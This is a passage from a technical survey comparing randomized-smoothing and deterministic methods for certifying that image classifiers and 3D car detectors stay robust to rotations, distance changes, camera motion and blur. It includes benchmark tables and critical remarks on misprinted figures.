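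LiDAR scans are a larger concern because a slight turn of the car can move a measured point by several metres. This happens when a laser beam that just missed the car, and hit something behind it, now hits the car instead. If the coordinates are in metres, a one-metre jump in a single point is already four standard deviations at σp = 0.25, and no certificate can cover more than 2.35. In that case, the distances measured for the published certificates cannot include such jumps, whereas a real scan of a turning car would contain many. The ℓ2 distance also requires both scans to have the same number of points in the same order, which real scans do not guarantee.

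Li and colleagues prove their Lipschitz bound for rotated photographs from the formula for bilinear interpolation. Huang and colleagues use only the simulator's outputs, which makes their method easy to apply to other transformations but leaves them no formula from which to derive such a bound. Their guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence provided that the assumption holds in every cell.

### Results in simulated traffic

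Huang and colleagues certified 62 scenarios for each of the two transformations. They divided the 60° range into 600 cells of 0.1° and the 5 m range into 500 cells of 0.01 m, and ran each detector on 1,000 noisy copies per cell. The attacks searched a grid ten times as fine. The noise level was the same for the camera and the LiDAR, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance, so the experiments did not test treating the sensors differently.

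The 62 scenarios combine three car colours, with and without buildings and pedestrians, at only 15 places in the same simulated town that the training images come from. Each scenario accounts for 1.6 percentage points, and scenarios at the same place are probably similar, so small differences between detectors mean little. The certificates hold at 95% confidence, so up to three of the 62 could be invalid on average. This is a much weaker standard than the 99.9% that Li and colleagues use.

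The first table gives results for rotations within ±30°. MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only LiDAR, and the other three detectors use both. All five detect and locate every car correctly before it is rotated.

| Detector | Detection, undefended, attacked | Detection, smoothed, attacked | Detection, certified | Overlap, smoothed, attacked | Overlap, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
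| MonoCon | 32.3% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 54.8% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 3.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 3.2% | 93.5% | 99.7% (misprint) | 100% | 0% |

The 99.7% figure for MVX-Net's certified detection must be an error. Certified detection cannot exceed detection under attack, and no whole number of scenarios out of 62 gives that percentage.

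The preprint's headline figures of 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap come from different detectors. FocalsConv achieves the detection figure but has no certified overlap. CLOCs achieves the overlap figure but has certified detection in only half of the 62 scenarios, so both guarantees hold together for CLOCs in at least two and at most 31 scenarios.

FocalsConv's result is a real failure of the detector, not a weakness of the proof. When the rotation range grows from ±10° to ±15°, the share of scenarios in which its box overlap passes under attack drops to zero, from 100% with smoothing and 96.8% without. The detector still reports a car with high confidence but places the box inaccurately. With smoothing, the overlap never fell below 0.3 under attack, so the box is still roughly in the right place.

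By contrast, MVX-Net's box overlap passes the threshold in every scenario under attack, but no scenario receives a certificate, even at ±10°. The pessimistic bound on overlap is a likely cause. If the predicted position varies a lot between noisy copies, the median can stay accurate while the limits on each coordinate become very wide. In the preprint's results, no detector has any certified overlap at the stricter threshold of 0.8, although CLOCs reaches 0.8 under attack in 67.7% of scenarios at ±30°.

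Detection certificates for rotation are much tighter. The certified detection rate equals the rate under attack for three of the detectors, and the two differ by three scenarios for MonoCon. SECOND's certified rate is 0% because its smoothed confidence never stays above the 0.8 threshold, but it provably stays above 0.5 in 62.9% of scenarios and above 0.2 in all of them.

Smoothing can also make a detector worse. Within ±20°, undefended CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scenario, while smoothed CLOCs did so in only half. The smoothed version does better at ±30°, where the undefended version almost always fails. Raising the noise level to σ = 0.5 increased CLOCs' certified detection at ±30° from 50.0% to 79.0%, and its certified overlap at ±25° from 67.7% to 91.9%. The overlap figures printed for ±30° at this noise level are unreliable because they match those for σ = 0.25, and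 the figure at the 0.3 threshold exceeds the one for ±25°, although a larger range cannot have more certificates.

The second table gives results for a car between 10 and 15 metres away.

| Detector | Detection, undefended, attacked | Detection, smoothed, attacked | Detection, certified | Overlap, smoothed, attacked | Overlap, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 27.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
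| SECOND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 64.5% | 83.9% | 61.3% | 80.6% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 21.0% | 95.2% | 85.5% | 100% | 0% |

The gaps are wider for detection here too. The largest is for FocalsConv between 10 and 12 metres, where 96.8% of scenarios pass under attack but only 4.8% are certified. A certificate requires well over half the noisy copies to score above 0.8, so a detector whose median score is only just above 0.8 passes every attack but still fails certification.

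Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors using both a camera and LiDAR are more robust than those using only one. The results for CLOCs and MVX-Net support this, but FocalsConv does worse than the camera-only MonoCon when the distance changes. Certified detection over the full 5 m is zero for FocalsConv and 27.4% for MonoCon. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv may rely heavily on the image, and that robustness depends on how a detector combines its sensors as well as how many it has.

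## Deterministic verification and other smoothing methods compared

Because they rely on random noise, smoothing certificates hold only with high probability and apply to a vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the trained network itself. Deterministic verifiers avoid both drawbacks. They compute a region that contains every image the transformation can produce within a given parameter range, pass that region through the network layer by layer, and check that the correct class always has the highest score. They use no random sampling, so if the check succeeds and the software is correct, no parameter in that range changes the network's prediction.

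### How DeepG encloses a rotated pixel

The simplest region, used by the Interval method, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit. In the earlier example of a black picture with one white pixel immediately to the right of the centre, the value at that position after a turn by θ is cos θ × (1 − sin θ). This falls from 1 at 0° to 0.433 at 30°, so the limits are 0.433 and 1. Because the method limits each pixel separately, its region includes pictures in which this pixel has its value for 0° and a neighbour has its value for 30°, although no rotation produces them.

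DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) keeps the connection by bounding each pixel between two linear functions of the parameter. For the white pixel, a straight line from 1 at 0° to 0.433 at 30° stays within 0.0045 of the true value. Shifting the line up and down by that amount gives bounds that are 0.009 apart, compared with 0.567 for the interval. The bounds for all pixels depend on the same θ, so pixel changes that cancel out in the real image largely cancel out in the bounds too.

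Finding a good line is easy, but proving that it is a valid limit takes more work. For the lower limit, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit a line close below these values.
2. Bound how far the line can rise above the true value at the angles in between.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In the second step, Durand and colleagues bound the violation on an interval of width s by averaging the violations at its two ends and adding Ls/2, where L is a Lipschitz constant. The fine grid for rotation bounds squared distances in the same way. If the result is not within a chosen tolerance, the program halves the interval and repeats. For the white pixel, the violation changes by at most 2.2 per radian, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows intervals of up to 0.52°, or 58 intervals for the 30° range. The program usually needs fewer, because it splits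 only where the bound is still too high.

### A rotation as extra layers of the network

Semantify-NN, from 2020, adds layers in front of the network that take the angle as input and return the rotated picture. The angle is the extended network's only input, and the angles within 10° of zero form an ordinary one-dimensional ball, so a verifier designed for small input changes can handle them. The new layers are the difficult part, because they compute sines, cosines and interpolation weights, and the verifier has to bound each of these curves above and below with simpler functions.

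The encoding is exact when the picture changes linearly with the parameter. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses this for camera shake, which it models as motion blur rather than a change of pose. A strength z between 0 and 1 controls the blur. At z = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at z = 1 each pixel becomes the average of itself and its neighbours along a line. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and its two neighbours have 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.6, so the blurred value is 0.9 − 0.3z. The extra layer needs only one multiplication and one addition per pixel.

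Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images. For blurs 3 to 9 pixels long, the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample for every image. For diagonal blur of any strength up to the maximum, it proved 40 of the 50 images robust at a length of 3 pixels and 17 at a length of 9. The 3-pixel case took about four minutes per image.

An older method that gives each pixel its own interval verified none of the pictures, even for the smallest blur. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the older method covers every blur with weights between 0 and 1. But its intervals also include pictures that no single blur can produce, and the verifier easily found counterexamples among them.

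### Why large networks are difficult

Layers that only multiply by fixed weights and add do not loosen linear bounds. The bounds loosen at the activation functions between these layers, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a value v is known only to lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear upper bound on ReLU is (v + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at v = 0, where the true output is 0. If v lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. Wider input ranges therefore produce larger errors, which carry over into later layers.

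Verifiers can remove this error by handling negative and positive values of v separately, since ReLU is linear in each case. This is a form of branch and bound, which splits a problem until every part is easy enough to decide. But 50 such neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases. Methods that stop splitting earlier are faster but leave some pictures undecided. On CIFAR-100 with rotations of up to ±10°, *GSmooth* lists a certified accuracy of 0% for DeepG and at most 21.7% for Semantify-NN.

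The type of layer and the size of the input region can matter more to a deterministic verifier than the number of parameters, and a rotation of 30° makes the region very large. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and ImageNet-sized inputs. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 scored queries on this classifier, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. It solved only 62.5% of the queries on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The verifier's developers had proposed the vision transformer benchmark and removed the easy queries from it.

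### Camera movement over a flat surface

Durand and colleagues extend the linear bounds from flat rotations to camera movements. Two photographs of the same plane are related by a homography, a formula that links each pixel in one picture to a point in the other. Suppose a pixel lies a columns and b rows from the centre, and the focal length is f. When the camera yaws by ψ, the pixel takes its value from the point at

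column = f(f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ), row = fb/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ),

also measured from the centre. The denominator reaches zero only at yaw angles of 72° or more in their experiments, so within small ranges the slope is finite and gives a Lipschitz constant for every pixel.

This approach needs no point cloud. The scene has to be flat only if the camera changes position, because turning a camera about its own centre does not shift near objects relative to distant ones. However, the program has to fill in whatever enters the picture from outside, and by default it uses black. On CIFAR-10, 34% of pictures were provably robust to yaw of up to 2.5° when the program filled the gap with black, and 42% were when it used a mirror image of the border.

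The table gives the percentage of 100 pictures that Durand and colleagues proved robust, using one competition network for each dataset.

| Movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% |
| Pitch | 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% |

Roll is the ordinary rotation of a flat image. The 69% covers a range of 5°, whereas the grid certificates of Li and colleagues reach 70.6% on CIFAR-10 over a range of 20°. But the networks differ, and Li and colleagues trained theirs on rotated images. On MNIST, the share certified for yaw falls as the network gets deeper, from 25% with two layers to 15% with four and 7% with six.

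On a laptop, computing the pixel bounds for a CIFAR-10 image took 31 minutes on average, and verifying the network took 41 seconds. The bounds do not depend on the network, so, like the covering error of a grid, they can be computed once and reused for several classifiers.

On a traffic sign network, none of the pictures received a certificate for any movement. This probably reflects a real weakness in the network, since in the competition α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to small pixel changes for 43 of 45 queries on traffic sign networks and verified none. Some pictures may still be robust, because 178 of the 600 queries timed out and a counterexample within the linear bounds need not be a real camera view.

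Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. They reduced the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible, and trained a small ResNet with ordinary methods. It classified about 91% of test pictures correctly. Of the correctly classified pictures, only 16% were provably robust to camera movements of 10 cm, and 1% to rotations of 1°. Without accuracy under attack for comparison, it is unclear whether these low figures reflect fragile predictions or loose bounds.

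### Splitting the range

Deterministic methods also require choosing a spacing. On MNIST, the share of pictures that Durand and colleagues certified for yaw falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. Dividing the range into smaller intervals and verifying each one separately can certify some of the pictures that could not be certified over the whole range, because a short stretch of a curve is closer to a straight line and the network's inputs vary less within each interval.

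The intervals cover the whole range, so no covering error is needed. As they shrink, the bounds approach the actual rotated images. If the ordinary network gives the correct class a clear lead at every angle, a finite number of intervals is enough to prove it. A smoothing grid needs the smoothed classifier to have a positive radius at every angle, which depends on how the network handles noise. With several axes, the number of intervals multiplies as the number of grid points does.

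### The MetaRoom benchmark

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, applied deterministic verification to rendered camera views. The method divides the range of poses densely, projects a point cloud at each division and bounds the pixel values by linear programming. It took less computation than smoothing at small ranges.

The competition uses a simpler version in which each query sets lower and upper limits for every pixel. The images have 32 × 56 pixels in three colours, or 5,376 values, and the networks have between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters. The camera moves forwards or backwards by, for example, 0.01 mm, or yaws by, for example, 0.00025°. The table gives the results for 100 queries.

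| Verifier | Proved robust | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 |
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 |

Nearly all the queries are solved because the movements are tiny. When the camera moves forwards by 0.01 mm, a point 2.8 m away shifts by at most 0.0001 pixels. Covering the ±10 mm that Hu and colleagues certify with pixel noise would take 1,000 such intervals, fewer than their 3,500 grid poses, and no interval requires noisy copies. However, the benchmark tests only the interval around the starting pose, on pictures with an eighth as many pixels. A single failure among the 1,000 intervals would also invalidate the certificate for the full ±10 mm.

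### Software errors instead of sampling errors

In the MetaRoom results, PyRAT proved 97 pictures robust, but three other verifiers each found counterexamples for five of them. The organisers discovered that the same counterexample can succeed on one computer and fail on another because of rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, two of PyRAT's proofs counted as wrong.

Another benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 contains only queries with hidden counterexamples, so every proof of robustness is an error. NeuralSAT returned 12 such proofs in 50 queries and CORA returned 18. Durand and colleagues corrected their code in April 2026 by adding a term missing from the Lipschitz constant. If that constant is too small, the bounds on pixel values can exclude values that actually occur.

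Smoothing software can have bugs too, as the corrected results of Fischer and colleagues show, and its certificates are subject to sampling error even when the code is correct.

### Smoothing without a grid

*GSmooth* avoids the grid by training a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the transformation. The surrogate encodes the angle θ and the picture x separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum into a rotated picture:

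τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

The additions inside the surrogate compose exactly, although rotations of a pixel image do not. The method then adds two kinds of noise, with standard deviation σ₁ on the angle and σ₂ on the code. When F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/(2K), where K = √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

Here d measures the part of the transformation that does not compose. It is the largest difference, over the allowed parameters, between the slopes of F₁ and F₂ along the transformed pictures. If d is zero, the radius is the same as with noise on the angle alone. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.2, raising d from 0 to 0.3 raises K from 2 to 2.5, so the radius shrinks by a fifth.

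The certificate also requires d to be a true maximum over the whole parameter range, and the surrogate's images to stay within a known distance of the real ones throughout that range. Testing finitely many angles does not establish either condition, so replacing the grid with the surrogate still leaves the need to control what happens between tested angles.

*GSmooth* certifies 54.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of scale, compared with 58.8% for the grid, so it trails on scaling as well as rotation. Its main advantage is that it applies to transformations without a simple formula. For instance, it certifies 39.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotational blur and 45.3% against pixelation, and none of the methods it is compared with has a result for either.

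*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) covers only composable transformations, so it needs no surrogate. It bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change with the transformation's parameter. *GSmooth* includes a similar theorem, in which the radius depends on how a change in the adversary's parameter alters the combined parameter. The approach suits changes of brightness and contrast, but not rotations of photographs, because interpolation prevents them from composing exactly.

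The next table compares translation results from *GSmooth* for shifts of up to 8 pixels on MNIST and 20 pixels on the other datasets. VeriVis is a deterministic method that checks every whole-pixel shift.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GSmooth* | 98.7% | 82.2% | 42.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 99.6% | 80.8% | 41.3% |
| Fischer and colleagues | 99.6% | 78.8% | – |
| VeriVis | 98.8% | 65.0% | 24.2% |
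| Semantify-NN | 98.8% | 65.0% | 24.2% |
| DeepG | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

VeriVis checks every shift, so it gives the exact robust accuracy of the tested network, and a tighter proof could not raise that figure. The smoothed classifiers therefore score higher because they are more robust, or because their certificates do not account for errors at the border.

### Cheaper checks at the grid points

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a proxy certificate, a quick test that predicts whether the full certificate would succeed. They first run the full procedure on 200 to 500 unlabelled images to set a confidence threshold. Each new input then needs one noisy copy for the certificate and 50 for the class label, instead of 2,000 in total.

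With the proxy, the guarantee becomes marginal, so it holds on average over inputs and not for each one. With the usual setting, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack changes their class. The proxy also approves fewer images than the full certificate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it approves 56.1% instead of 70.1% at radius 0.14, and 29.0% instead of 54.7% at radius 0.5.

Using a separate proxy at each grid point would be impractical because the error rates add up. To keep the total at 5% over 556 grid points, each proxy's error rate could be at most 0.009%, and the calibration formula would then require more than 11,000 pictures.

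A single proxy for the whole range would be more realistic. Calibrating it on 200 ImageNet pictures would take 130 hours, at 39 minutes per picture, but each new upright picture would then need very little computation. However, if the proxy approved 30% of all pictures and the permitted error rate were 5% of all pictures, one approval in six could be wrong. The proxy would also save little computation when measuring certified accuracy, since a test set of 500 pictures is not much larger than the calibration set.

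Another way to save computation, while keeping the guarantee for each picture, is to use a network with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. A single evaluation of such a network gives a certified radius without sampling. The proof of the grid theorem still applies because it works with any certified ball, whether or not it comes from smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 41.2% for one such network, LipNeXt-2B, on upright ImageNet pictures at radius 0.14.

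A radius of 0.14 is about a quarter of the 0.6 used in the earlier examples, so the grid would need roughly four times as many points. The 10,000-point ImageNet grid would then require about 40,000 evaluations per picture, compared with up to 100 million for smoothing. The network would have to reach that radius at every angle, and the bound on the covering error would also have to shrink.

### The methods side by side

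In the table, "certain" assumes correct software. "Not required" means the proof works without special training, although robustly trained networks usually get more certificates.

| Method | Guarantee | Retraining | Largest case | Axes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pixel noise (Li and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence | With noise and rotations | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 pixels | One, plus brightness | Noisy copies at every grid point |
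| Angle and pixel noise (Fischer and colleagues) | Probabilistic; random attacks only on ImageNet | With noise | ImageNet pictures | One angle or two shifts | Nested sampling |
| Camera pose noise (Hu and colleagues, 2022) | 99% confidence | With moved views | ResNet-50, 160 × 90 | One | Many views, also during use |
| *GSmooth* | Probabilistic, if the surrogate's limits hold | Classifier and surrogate | ResNet-110, 32 × 32 | One for rotation | Training and bounding the surrogate |
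| DeepG | Certain | Not required | CIFAR-10 pictures, 32 × 32 | Several, by splitting each | Pixel bounds for every interval |
| Semantify-NN | Certain | Not required | CIFAR pictures, 32 × 32 | One for rotation | Bounding the added layers |
| Durand and colleagues | Certain; flat scene if the camera changes position | Not required | Small ResNet, 32 × 32 | One of six at a time | Pixel bounds |
| Brückner and Lomuscio | Certain, for motion blur | Not required | ResNet-18, 32 × 32 | One blur strength | Branch and bound |
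| MetaRoom verifiers | Certain within the listed pixel limits | Not required | 7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 | One | A query for every tiny interval |
| Proxy certificates (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | At most 5% false approvals on average | Calibration only | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Not tested on rotation | Full certificates for calibration |
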